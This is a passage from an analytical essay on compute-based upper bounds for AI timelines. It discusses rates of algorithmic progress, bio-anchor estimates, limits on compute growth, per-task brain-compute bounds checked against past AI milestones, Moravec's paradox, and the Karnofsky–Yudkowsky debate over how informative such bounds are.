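Computer chess shows how large this effect can be. In a discussion that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Christiano compared the program Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with the much newer Stockfish 8. With modern algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less compute, but almost no amount of compute would have brought the old algorithms to the 2015 level of play. The gain from those twenty years of progress is therefore much larger when measured at the 2015 level than at the 1995 level.

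This is a problem for the idea of effective compute. Epoch AI explains the measure with a line showing how capability rises with training compute. A better algorithm shifts the line left, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability, and the size of the shift is the gain in efficiency. One number can describe that gain if the line shifts by the same factor everywhere, but if the new algorithm helps large runs more than small ones, the number depends on the scale at which researchers measure it.

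Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Cotra's rate. If efficiency doubles only every two or three years, he argued, a programmer limited to the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with only 8 to 16 times as much compute, which he found absurd. Mark Xu, another participant in the discussion, suggested that every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, beyond which it adds very little, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. On this view, a single growth rate can describe progress only while researchers keep finding algorithms that work at larger scales.

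Recent estimates of algorithmic progress mostly agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three for language models. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues took the fall in the price of using open models, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and got about threefold a year. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and can see research that outsiders can't, guessed about fourfold.

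MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025, much faster than the older estimate of about threefold a year. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them. Unlike the older estimate, this one includes post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

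The result depends heavily on where the line starts. Critics point out that two of the models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do. Later models could easily be more efficient than these two, even if the best algorithms had improved much less.

Developers who reproduce an existing capability also have an advantage over those who reached it first, because they know it is possible and can often train on text written by a stronger model. A date for human-level AI depends on how quickly developers can reach a capability for the first time, so the estimates of three- to fourfold a year are a better choice for g, unless the forecaster wants to know how soon after the first human-level AI a smaller company could build another.

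This table shows how long it takes to close a gap of ten orders of magnitude at each rate, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year throughout:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| 1.3, Cotra's assumption | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 58 | 5.7 |
| 60 | 216 | 4.3 |

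The disagreement between threefold and fourfold moves the date by only a year. Leaving out algorithmic progress altogether nearly doubles the wait.

### Should a bound count algorithmic progress?

In *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, Fabien Roger deliberately leaves out algorithmic progress. He assumes that AI labs won't be much worse than nature at turning compute into intelligence, and asks only when they will have as much physical compute as nature used. He thinks this assumption is most plausible when labs reach that amount of compute. If that takes another twenty years, they will also have had twenty years to improve their algorithms, and it would be very surprising if they were still far behind nature. Algorithmic progress therefore "cancels out" the inefficiency of today's methods. Roger discussed this with Cotra, who thought the assumption was reasonable.

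A forecaster who starts from nature's compute and also counts algorithmic progress may be counting the same progress twice. Today's methods are less efficient than nature, so using nature's figure without raising it already assumes that progress will close the gap. The forecaster then lowers the figure for the same progress, as if developers already matched nature today.

Suppose nature used 10³¹ FLOP, the largest training run today uses 10²⁵, and today's methods are 1,000 times less efficient than nature's. Each year, physical compute grows 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold.

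| Method | Gap in orders of magnitude | Yearly growth | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the inefficiency and count algorithmic progress (Cotra) | 9 | 10.8 | 8.7 |
| Leave out both (Roger) | 6 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Leave out the inefficiency but count algorithmic progress | 6 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Add the inefficiency but leave out algorithmic progress | 9 | 3.6 | 16.2 |

Cotra's method gives the right date if all its inputs are right. Counting algorithmic progress but ignoring the inefficiency gives a date about three years too early, so it isn't a safe upper bound. Roger's method gives a date two years too late, which is acceptable for an upper bound. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers make up a factor of 1,000 in 6.3 years. By the time they have 10³¹ FLOP of physical compute, their algorithms are about 140 times as efficient as nature's.

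Roger's shortcut fails when developers get the compute before their algorithms have had time to catch up with nature's, as with the lifetime estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP. He notes that this much compute had only just become affordable, so there were no further decades of progress to cancel out the inefficiency. If today's methods were 1,000 times less efficient than a child's, his date would be too early. He answers that current algorithms are probably not much worse than nature's, but the amount of data they need makes this doubtful.

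The shortcut is therefore safe only if closing the gap in physical compute takes longer than making algorithms as efficient as nature. With these growth rates and a starting inefficiency of 1,000, the compute gap has to be at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. If algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra expected, they would take about 26 years to match nature's efficiency, and the compute gap would have to be more than 14 orders of magnitude.

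Roger's estimates for repeating evolution easily meet the first condition. His figure is 10³¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP for a greatly accelerated evolution, with about a thousand generations of 10,000 individuals. For a million generations of a billion individuals, which is closer to the evolution of mammals, it is 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ FLOP. Leaving out algorithmic progress makes sense for numbers this large, and it means he doesn't have to forecast that progress for the rest of the century.

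### When growth slows down

All these dates assume that developers can keep increasing compute at the same rate. Most of the recent growth in physical compute has come from spending more money, and spending can't keep growing this fast for long. Roger considers spending limits of $1 billion and $100 billion for the largest run. He thinks nobody is likely to spend more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, unless human-level AI has arrived or is about to.

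Once spending reaches its limit, physical compute grows only as fast as its price falls relative to the size of the economy. Roger estimates this rate at 1.35-fold a year. Closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude with physical compute alone would then take 77 years instead of 18. At 2020 prices, $100 billion buys 10²⁸ FLOP. If the price trend continues to 2100, the same share of the economy will buy almost 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP. If prices fall by only six orders of magnitude, about the most Cotra thought possible this century, it will buy 10³⁴ FLOP.

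An objection by the blogger Nostalgebraist matters most at this step. He argued that Cotra's whole model was essentially the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and faster chips, would continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough compute for anything, even repeating evolution. Alexander replies in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast has such background assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating the date.

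Alexander seems to be right about the next few years. If each year effective compute grows 10.7-fold and compute gets cheaper by a factor of 1.35, cheaper compute supplies only about an eighth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast date in 2030 wouldn't change much if Moore's law stopped tomorrow. But Nostalgebraist's point is strong for an anchor that developers can't reach before spending levels off, because cheaper chips would then be the only source of growth in physical compute.

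Power is likely to become a limit at about the same time as money. Crox thought compute could keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, and his forecast assumed that growth would start to slow in 2025. To keep up the pace after 2030, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for its next model. He thought energy supply would start to limit training runs at about 10²⁹ FLOP, and chip production and a shortage of data would start to do so at about 10³⁰. At around 10³¹, developers would have trouble moving data between chips quickly enough. If the largest run grew 3.6-fold a year from the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, it would reach 10²⁹ by late 2029.

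If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would be equivalent to about 6 × 10³³ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is more than Cotra's medians for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, and about a fifth of her medium-horizon median. Developers could therefore reach or nearly reach four of her six medians before these limits slow them much.

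The dates for the long-horizon and evolution anchors depend on growth after 2030. Suppose that from then on physical compute grows only 1.35-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, developers reach 10³⁸ FLOP in about 2037 and 10⁴¹ in about 2042. But algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments that need compute. If it slows in the same proportion as growth in physical compute, the dates become about 2047 and 2060.

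Research done by AI could instead make algorithms improve faster, as in Davidson's model. A forecaster who wants a cautious upper bound shouldn't rely on this speedup, because it assumes that AI will already be good at research, which is one of the abilities whose arrival the forecaster is trying to predict.

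## Applying the bound to a single task

Forecasts like Cotra's concern AI that can do nearly everything people do, so we can't yet tell whether they are right. A forecaster can apply the same reasoning to one task, such as playing Go or driving a car. AI has already matched people at several tasks, and for those tasks we can check how well the bound worked.

### Rules based on the brain's speed

The simplest rules for single tasks start from how slow neurons are. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues noted in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987) that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, which gives the brain time for only about a hundred steps in a row. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps and were much less general.

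This 100-step rule doesn't limit how much the brain does at each step. With 10¹¹ neurons working at once, a hundred steps could involve 10¹³ neuron updates. Feldman and colleagues also used the number of neurons to rule out some methods the brain might use to see. The eye has more than a million output cells, so a method with a separate unit for every line joining two of them would need more units than the brain has neurons.

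A philosophy page from the University of Hong Kong makes two objections to the rule. The first is that the number of steps depends on what counts as one. Pressing "print" is a single step for the user, but the computer then has to print every letter. This matters to a forecaster because one step by a real neuron may be worth several by an artificial one. The second objection is that the rule is often used to argue that the brain can't work like an ordinary program, but ordinary programs can also do many things at once. This doesn't matter to a forecaster, who only wants to know how many steps are enough.

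Sutskever used similar reasoning to decide what kind of network to build. According to Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, he reasoned that people need roughly a tenth of a second to recognise an object or a spoken word, and that a neuron fires about ten times in that period. An artificial network processes its input one layer at a time, so ten layers should be enough. *The Future of AI* (2024), a summary of a talk he gave that December, describes his claim from ten years earlier that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second.

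Sutskever's argument, from an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, has two parts. First, the brain's speed suggests that a large, deep network can solve the task with some setting of its parameters. Second, developers only have to collect enough data and train the network to find that setting. The brain is evidence for only the first part. Sutskever believed the second because of his own experience training deep networks. The second part is a version of premise 3, that developers can find the program.

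Both parts held for image recognition. Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, which won the main image recognition competition in 2012. But ten layers weren't enough for the best results. Sutskever told Beyer in 2015 that the best vision networks were getting deeper every year and already had 25 or more steps. At the end of that year Microsoft released ResNet-152, which has 152 layers. At ten layers per tenth of a second, 152 layers would take 1.5 seconds, much longer than a person needs to recognise a picture. A layer of artificial neurons probably does less than a layer of real ones, since Beniaguev and colleagues needed seven layers to imitate a single neuron.

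Ng (2016) gave a looser rule in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*. If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote, we can probably automate it now or soon. The rule summarised what developers could do with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples to turn an input into a simple response. He didn't derive it from neurons. The tasks he listed were spotting suspicious behavior in security video, finding abusive posts, and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

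Ng added that the method needs a huge amount of data, such as tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for speech recognition. He also warned that one-second tasks are often parts of something larger. In the pedestrian example, suppose a system judges the road once a second and makes one mistake in a million judgements. That error rate would be excellent for tagging photos, but a car would make a mistake about every 278 hours of driving.

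Ng's rule was a good guide to recognising things, but it didn't reliably show what AI couldn't do, because a task that takes people more than a second of thought may still be easy for a computer. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, even though people need more than a second per move to play chess at that level.

### A formula for one task

None of these rules says how much compute a developer needs. For that, a forecaster can adapt the lifetime estimate to one task:

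training FLOP = brain FLOP/s × share of the brain engaged × seconds of learning

With Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, three examples come out as follows:

| Task | Share of the brain | Learning time | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or eight hours a day for 19 years | 2 × 10²³ |
| Recognising objects in images | 0.1 | 10⁸ seconds, or the waking life of a child of nearly five | 10²² |
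| Driving | 1 | 3.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or the waking life of a 17-year-old | 3.6 × 10²³ |

The share and the learning time are both judgement calls, and changing either can move the result a long way:

| Task | Changed assumption | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Go | A tenth of the brain | 2 × 10²² |
| Go | 10,000 hours of practice | 3.6 × 10²² |
| Recognising objects in images | The whole brain | 10²³ |
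| Recognising objects in images | 0.01% of the brain | 10¹⁹ |
| Driving | A tenth of the brain | 3.6 × 10²² |
| Driving | Ten hours of lessons | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |

A forecaster who wants an upper bound can always set the share to 1, since no task uses more than the whole brain. Smaller shares are harder to defend. The share of 0.1 (10%) for recognising objects is the most that Carlsmith allowed for the whole visual cortex, and his middle estimate for that task alone was only 0.01% to 0.1%. Using 0.01% instead of 10% changes the result by a factor of 1,000.

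Learning time is the bigger problem for driving. A teenager may need only about ten hours of lessons, but has already spent 17 years learning to see, judge distances and guess what other people are about to do. A developer who starts with a randomly initialized network has to train all of those skills, so the bound should include the whole 17 years. If the developer starts with a network that somebody else has already trained on images and video, part of that training is done, and the rest could take much less compute.

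But little of what a child learns about the world helps with Go, so the formula counts only practice at the game.

The results also depend on the estimate of the brain's computation. Using either end of Carlsmith's main range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would lower or raise all three by a factor of 100. The formula also assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a person and starts with whatever evolution gives a newborn. Cotra doubted this, so she multiplied her lifetime estimate by 1,000. Doing the same here would raise the figure for Go to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without that allowance, the bound is 1,000 times lower and real systems could more easily exceed it, so comparing it with them is a harder test of the formula.

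### How the bound has done

The table below compares the formula's results with training compute from Epoch AI's records of hundreds of AI models. It uses the image figure for speech, since children learn to recognise words and objects at about the same age. It uses the driving figure for household manipulation, such as folding laundry. The third column gives the year a developer first trained any model with that much compute.

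| Task | Bound in FLOP | First run that large | When AI matched people | Compute of the system that did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 × 10²³ | 2020 | 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion | No figure |
| Go | 2 × 10²³ | 2020 | 2016, when AlphaGo beat an 18-time world champion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Image recognition | 10²² | 2019 | 2015, on the ImageNet test | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Speech recognition | 10²² | 2019 | 2016, on recorded phone calls | No figure |
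| Driving | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2021 | Only in some places and conditions | No figure |
| Household manipulation | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2021 | Not by mid-2025 | Larger runs, up to 2.5 × 10²⁴, have not been enough |

The bound held for the first four tasks. AlphaGo used about 100 times less compute than the bound, and Microsoft's 2015 image classifier used about 400 times less. Deep Blue has no training compute figure because it relied mostly on searching through possible moves rather than on training. Twenty years later, DeepMind used 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1,800 times less than the bound, to train AlphaZero to play chess far better than any person. Microsoft's speech system has no figure either, but it very probably used less than 10²² FLOP, since the largest figure in Epoch AI's table for any model up to that time is 6.6 × 10²¹.

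The records for Go conflict. An older post by Epoch AI puts two later versions, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, above 10²³ FLOP, while the newer table gives them 3.4 × 10²⁰ and 6.5 × 10²⁰. The figures differ by more than 150-fold, although Epoch AI describes even its most speculative figures as accurate to within a factor of 30. If the older figures are right, AlphaGo Zero was close to the bound or above it. But the older post also says these two programs used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, which would put the 2016 version well below the bound. KataGo, an open program from 2019 that is also stronger than the best human players, was trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even if that figure is 30 times too low, the bound still holds for Go.

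In other games the margin varied widely. Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019 after training on only 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But in the same year AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI's program beat the world champions at a restricted version of Dota 2 with 6.7 × 10²². Someone who had practised StarCraft II for eight hours a day since its release in 2010 would have used about 9.5 × 10²² FLOP by 2019. The same calculation for Dota 2, released in 2013, gives about 6.3 × 10²². Both programs used slightly more compute than this.

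The excess is too small to mean much, since the figure for the brain could be wrong by a factor of 100 and many professionals had played earlier versions of the games. But it shows that the formula doesn't always leave a wide margin. AlphaStar needed far more practice than any person, and it stayed near the bound only because its network was far smaller than a brain.

The bound fails most clearly for household manipulation. Developers have built robot systems with more than 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, including Google DeepMind's RT-2 (5.7 × 10²³) and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 (5.8 × 10²³). Yet Epoch AI found in 2025 that robots still struggled to handle a wide range of real-world objects and tasks with dexterity.

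Those totals are misleading, though, because most of the compute went into learning language and images. Google's PaLM-SayCan has the largest total, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but nearly all of it comes from PaLM, the language model inside it. π0.5 and Helix, two systems that companies built for handling objects, used 6.1 × 10²² and 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, both below the bound. A defender of the formula could therefore argue that nobody has yet tested it properly on this task.

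That defense leaves open why nobody has done so. Epoch AI notes that the largest manipulation models typically use about 1% as much compute as the largest models in other fields, so compute doesn't seem to be holding robots back. Data is a better explanation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes robotics companies as mostly trying to scale their own models on their own data, with little benefit from progress in the largest general models.

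A 17-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours. A hundred robots running continuously could collect that much experience in six weeks. But if robots learn 1,000 times less efficiently than people, they need 100 million hours, which would take a thousand robots more than eleven years. Premise 5, that compute is the only bottleneck, is false for this task unless developers find a cheaper source of experience or a better way to learn from it.

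### Comparing running compute

The engineer Eric Drexler made a similar comparison for the compute needed to run a system. Baidu's speech recognition system, Deep Speech 2, runs on about 10⁹ FLOP/s and gives results comparable to a person's. Drexler assumed that recognising speech takes about a thousandth of the brain. If the rest of the brain's work needs compute in the same proportion, reproducing all of it would take 10⁹ × 1,000 = 10¹² FLOP/s. A machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would then have a thousand times the brain's capacity. Drexler reached similar results for other systems and concluded, more cautiously, that such a machine probably has at least ten times the brain's capacity.

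Carlsmith applied the same functional method to the visual cortex but estimated 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Most of the difference comes from two assumptions. He gave image classification a smaller share of the brain than Drexler gave speech, and he assumed that a fully human-level classifier would need 100 times as much compute as existing ones. Dropping the factor of 100 would lower his estimate to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

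Drexler's comparison can only include tasks that AI already does. A task for which AI needs more compute than the brain is more likely to be one that AI can't do yet, and so to be missing from the comparison. His results are good evidence that the brain's capacity is a loose upper bound for recognising speech, but much weaker evidence that it is one for handling a slippery plate.

### Driving by sight

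Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has often argued that cameras are enough for a self-driving car because people drive with their eyes and brains. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's taxis also carry radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light.

Musk's argument applies the existence proof to sensors, and it is sound within limits. Human drivers show that the information reaching their eyes, with some help from hearing and the feeling of motion, is enough to drive as safely as people do. A car's cameras would also have to work about as well as eyes do in glare, rain and darkness, but companies can test whether they do.

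The argument doesn't show that anyone can write the software. A driver who sees a child's ball roll into the road decides to brake using years of knowledge about children, which a camera doesn't supply. In terms of the five premises, human drivers show that the sensors are sufficient, but they leave open S, the resources needed to find the program.

Musk's dates depended on S. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened on time. The formula wouldn't have supported either date, since no developer had trained any model with 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP before 2021. It would have suggested 2021 as a rough latest date, if software and data kept up.

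If a million cars each drive for one hour a day, they record ten times as many hours every day as a 17-year-old has been awake in their life, so total hours of data were not the obstacle. But most of those hours are uneventful, and a car has to handle rare situations that even a large fleet seldom meets.

Even if Musk's claim about cameras is right, other sensors may be the quicker route. With lidar, a car measures the distance to an object directly, so the software doesn't have to work it out from pictures. The hardware costs more, but the software is easier to develop. People drive without lidar, so it isn't necessary in principle, but this is no reason to expect the camera-only approach to succeed first.

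The brain also shows only that human-level performance is possible. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, says that about a million people die in car accidents worldwide each year, so the public may reasonably want cars that drive better than people. Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers but gives no crash figures.

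Crashes per mile vary by road, so a fair comparison requires human drivers on the same kinds of roads as the self-driving cars. If a person sits behind the wheel ready to take over, the crash rate measures the person and the software together. Dividing crashes by miles therefore doesn't give a fair comparison between Waymo's driverless taxis and Tesla's supervised cars. Deaths are especially hard to compare. American drivers have roughly one for every 100 million miles, so a fleet has to cover several hundred million miles before a difference in death rates means much.

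### Why some tasks are harder for AI than for people

In 1988 Moravec observed that computers easily reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests but struggle to see and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He thought this was because evolution had been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

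Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, partly agrees, but thinks age alone doesn't make a skill hard to match. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that a skill is hard to match when it is both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction. For most of its history, communication wasn't that valuable, because an animal gains little from communicating well if the animals around it can't.

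If Erdil is right, the task formula should give a tight bound for some tasks and a loose one for others. When evolution has had a long time to improve a skill, the brain probably uses its computation well, and a machine will need nearly as much or more. Arithmetic is too recent for evolution to have improved it much, so the brain probably does it inefficiently. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but took until the 2010s to match people at outlining each cat in a photo.

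Erdil also explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard. We tend to call a task hard if some people are much better at it than others. But natural selection removes large differences in skills that matter for survival, so almost everyone is good at them and they look easy. One mathematician might be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's. As a rough guide, Erdil therefore suggests that AI will match people earlier at tasks where the gap between typical and outstanding people, after equal training, is larger.

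From this he predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research relatively early, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music and parts of senior management. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He thought teachers and pharmacists would be easier to automate than those three because their work, though done in person, doesn't require unusual dexterity. He called the picture speculative, and it assumes that evolution didn't find the best design early and then stop improving it.

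Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the pattern. A proper test would involve rating a sample of all tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plotting the two ratings against each other. Researchers instead consider the tasks that interest them. They ignore the many that are easy for both, like playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, like predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing soccer and searching the web. The pattern would appear in these tasks even if human difficulty and AI difficulty were unrelated.

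This is a strong objection to the paradox as a general law, and it applies to the six tasks in the table above, which are all famous in AI. It is less of a problem for Erdil's explanation, which makes testable predictions about particular tasks.

Image recognition is an awkward case for Erdil. Vision is ancient and vital for survival, so the bound should be tight. But the first system to match people on ImageNet used about 400 times less compute than the formula allows, a wider margin than AlphaGo's. Erdil could answer that naming objects is a small part of vision, and with a share of 0.01% the margin disappears. The share is too uncertain to tell whether the bound is tight for image recognition. Narayanan points out that people cited computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning solved much of it in 2012 and 2013.

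Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs from the 1970s such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks by following fixed rules. These programs worked in narrow settings where the rules were complete, but failed in the real world because they lacked common sense. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning can't be separated from the much older abilities it depends on. If so, we can infer little from its recent origin about how hard it is to reproduce.

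He suggests that feedback may matter more than biology. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result at once, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and be told immediately which are good. Feedback and data explain most of the record at least as well as evolution does. Go has a perfect simulator, and image and speech recognition had large labelled collections, but household robots have neither. Erdil also considers data important, and expects the shortage to be especially severe in management, even though large organizations are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. When applying the formula to a new task, it is probably more useful to check the supply of data and feedback than to estimate how strongly evolution optimized the skill, because the supply is much easier to determine.

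### What counts as matching people

Human parity means performing as well as a stated group of people on a stated test or in stated real conditions. The bound depends on which group is chosen. A Go champion may have practised for 2 × 10⁸ seconds (about 56,000 hours), but a beginner with 100 hours of practice has used only 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, even if the whole brain's computation is counted. AlphaGo used more than that, so we can't tell from its record against champions whether the formula would have held for beginners.

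The choice of test matters just as much. On ImageNet, a person misclassified 5.1% of images and Microsoft's 2015 network misclassified 4.9%. But the human figure came mainly from one researcher who had practised sorting pictures into the test's 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A typical person would have done worse, so AI may have reached typical human performance on this test somewhat earlier.

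The networks were much less impressive outside the test. Carlsmith points out that adversarial examples, which are pictures altered in ways that hardly affect people, can fool them. He wrote in September 2020 that image networks still didn't clearly match human performance. A classifier called Noisy Student had already exceeded the bound of 10²² FLOP in 2019, using 2.6 × 10²². The bound held with a factor of 400 to spare under the ImageNet definition of parity, but it had apparently failed by 2020 if parity means recognising objects as reliably as people do in ordinary life.

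Different definitions of human-level driving give dates that are decades apart. Center for Data Innovation's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that five teams completed the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, in 2005. Carrying passengers through a well-mapped city took much longer, and driving anywhere a person can, in any weather, is harder still. The date also depends on which drivers the car is compared with. An average crash rate includes drunk, tired and newly qualified drivers, so a car could beat the average and still be more dangerous than a sober, experienced person. A forecaster has to choose a definition before working out a date, because it is easy to pick one afterwards that makes the forecast look right.

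## Whether a loose bound is still informative

AI beat the world chess champion in 1997, 23 years before any developer trained a model with as much compute as the brain-based upper bound for chess. The bound was correct, but using it to guess the date would have given a badly wrong answer. In 2021 Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether Cotra's biological anchors, which may be just as loose, are any use in forecasting transformative AI.

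### From affordable compute to a probability

Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's method with a climate model. Climate modellers try to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, and they combine their best guesses into a single estimate. Cotra left out factors that are easy to identify and almost certain to matter, so Karnofsky doesn't treat her median as the most likely year for transformative AI, which he would call "pinpointing". He uses her report for "bounding", or working out when it would be surprising if transformative AI still hadn't arrived.

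He thinks narrow systems are more likely to prove useful first and attract money, data and attention. Developers would then gradually broaden them until some combination could automate enough of science. She estimated the cost of a different route, in which one enormous model learns the hardest tasks by trial and error. Her bound still holds if he is right, because a cheaper route would only bring the date forward.

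For 2060, he cites Cotra's projection that developers will be able to afford to train models ten times the size of a brain, on tasks where even a single attempt takes a huge amount of computation. He adds that 40 years is a long time to improve algorithms, collect data and work on other obstacles. Cotra projects that by 2100 developers will be able to repeat all the computation of every animal in history. They will also have had 80 years to work on the problem, which is longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote.

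He then turns his degree of surprise into a probability and says how far someone could disagree before he would have trouble understanding their reasons:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

No formula connects the compute to these numbers. He reached the 50% by starting from "mild surprise" and lowering it to account for the burden of proof. He also relies on informal judgement to account for blockers such as a lack of practice environments. Progress could also be faster, since a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make the giant training runs unnecessary, or profits from AI could pay for research that leads to more profits.

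He expects developers to overcome the blockers mainly because they will have decades and a strong incentive, which is plausible but not measured. The case from compute is far stronger for 2100 than for 2060, yet his probability rises by only 17 percentage points between those dates. Most of the remaining one-third probability must therefore come from doubts that more compute can't settle.

The 50% limit for 2036 needs a separate argument, because an upper bound on a date doesn't imply that AI won't arrive well before it. Karnofsky argues that 15 years may be too short to assemble the right data, and that there won't be enough compute by then if long-horizon tasks turn out to matter. He also sees no particular reason to expect a completely new approach that soon.

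### Would the expensive route work?

Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thinks that Cotra, like Moravec, can graph the supply of compute but not the growth of knowledge, or how much compute AI requires at each level of knowledge. Knowledge is rarely lost, so the compute required keeps falling while the compute available keeps rising. We can predict that there will eventually be enough compute, but not when. In his view, the brain doesn't help us predict the date, because engineers will use a different design from evolution's.

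He then considers whether Cotra's figure is at least a soft upper bound on the compute required. He replies that this assumes the method whose compute she estimated can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he thought was probably false.

One of his historical examples is the Netflix Prize, which in 2006 offered a million dollars for better predictions of how people would rate films. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. There was no standard way then to get much better results by using far more compute, which is why the team didn't train one larger model, as a researcher today would expect. A forecaster could have calculated precisely how much compute a brain-sized version of that entry would need, but the program still wouldn't have worked.

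Yudkowsky also says that Cotra's estimate is predictably too high, since researchers will find more efficient methods. In his dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy points out that this is hard to combine with his other objection. If the method she assumes would work, her estimate is an upper bound, and more efficient methods can only bring the date forward. If it wouldn't work, AI might need more than she estimated, so nobody can say that her figure is predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He says that her estimate is nearly worthless as evidence, and that his own quite different model of AI makes her dates look too late. Those claims are consistent, but the first is no longer a reason to believe the second.

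Karnofsky replied that he didn't expect the exact design of GPT-3 to be enough either, but he considered something fairly close to it a strong contender, especially with decades of further work on algorithms and training environments. By this point the two men disagreed mainly about whether a modest variation on the methods of 2021 would reach human level with enough compute, which Karnofsky thought probable and Yudkowsky thought improbable.

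Along with his doubt, Yudkowsky offered a guess that we can now partly check. He suspected that a GPT model enlarged to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the day would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.

Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the scaling laws, the regular improvements that come with more training compute, had mostly held as of early 2026. There had been no paradigm shift of the kind he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. AI systems also kept improving long after GPT-4, so if the guess was that large neural networks would stall around that point, it was wrong.

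Taken literally, though, it is still untested, because nobody has trained a GPT model as large as a brain. Developers have also changed their methods. Around 2024 they began letting models do much more computation while answering a question (known as test-time compute). By rough estimates, GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each took around a hundred times as much as the one before. So a good part of the recent improvement came from something other than making the same network bigger.

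The bound holds if some modest variation on the method assumed in the estimate works, so the evidence since 2021 favors Karnofsky. But it is only evidence that the methods keep improving, and they could later level off below human performance.

### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also appealed to Platt's law, that human-level AI is always thirty years away. He suspected that forecasters adjust the inputs they know least about, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, until the answer sounds respectable. They needn't do this deliberately. If several of a model's inputs could reasonably be ten times higher or lower, a forecaster who gets a date that seems absurd has a natural reason to revisit them.

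Karnofsky's first answer was that people could accept the anchors without forecasting 30 years. His own median was about 40 years away, and several people he knew had read the same report and estimated 15 years or less.

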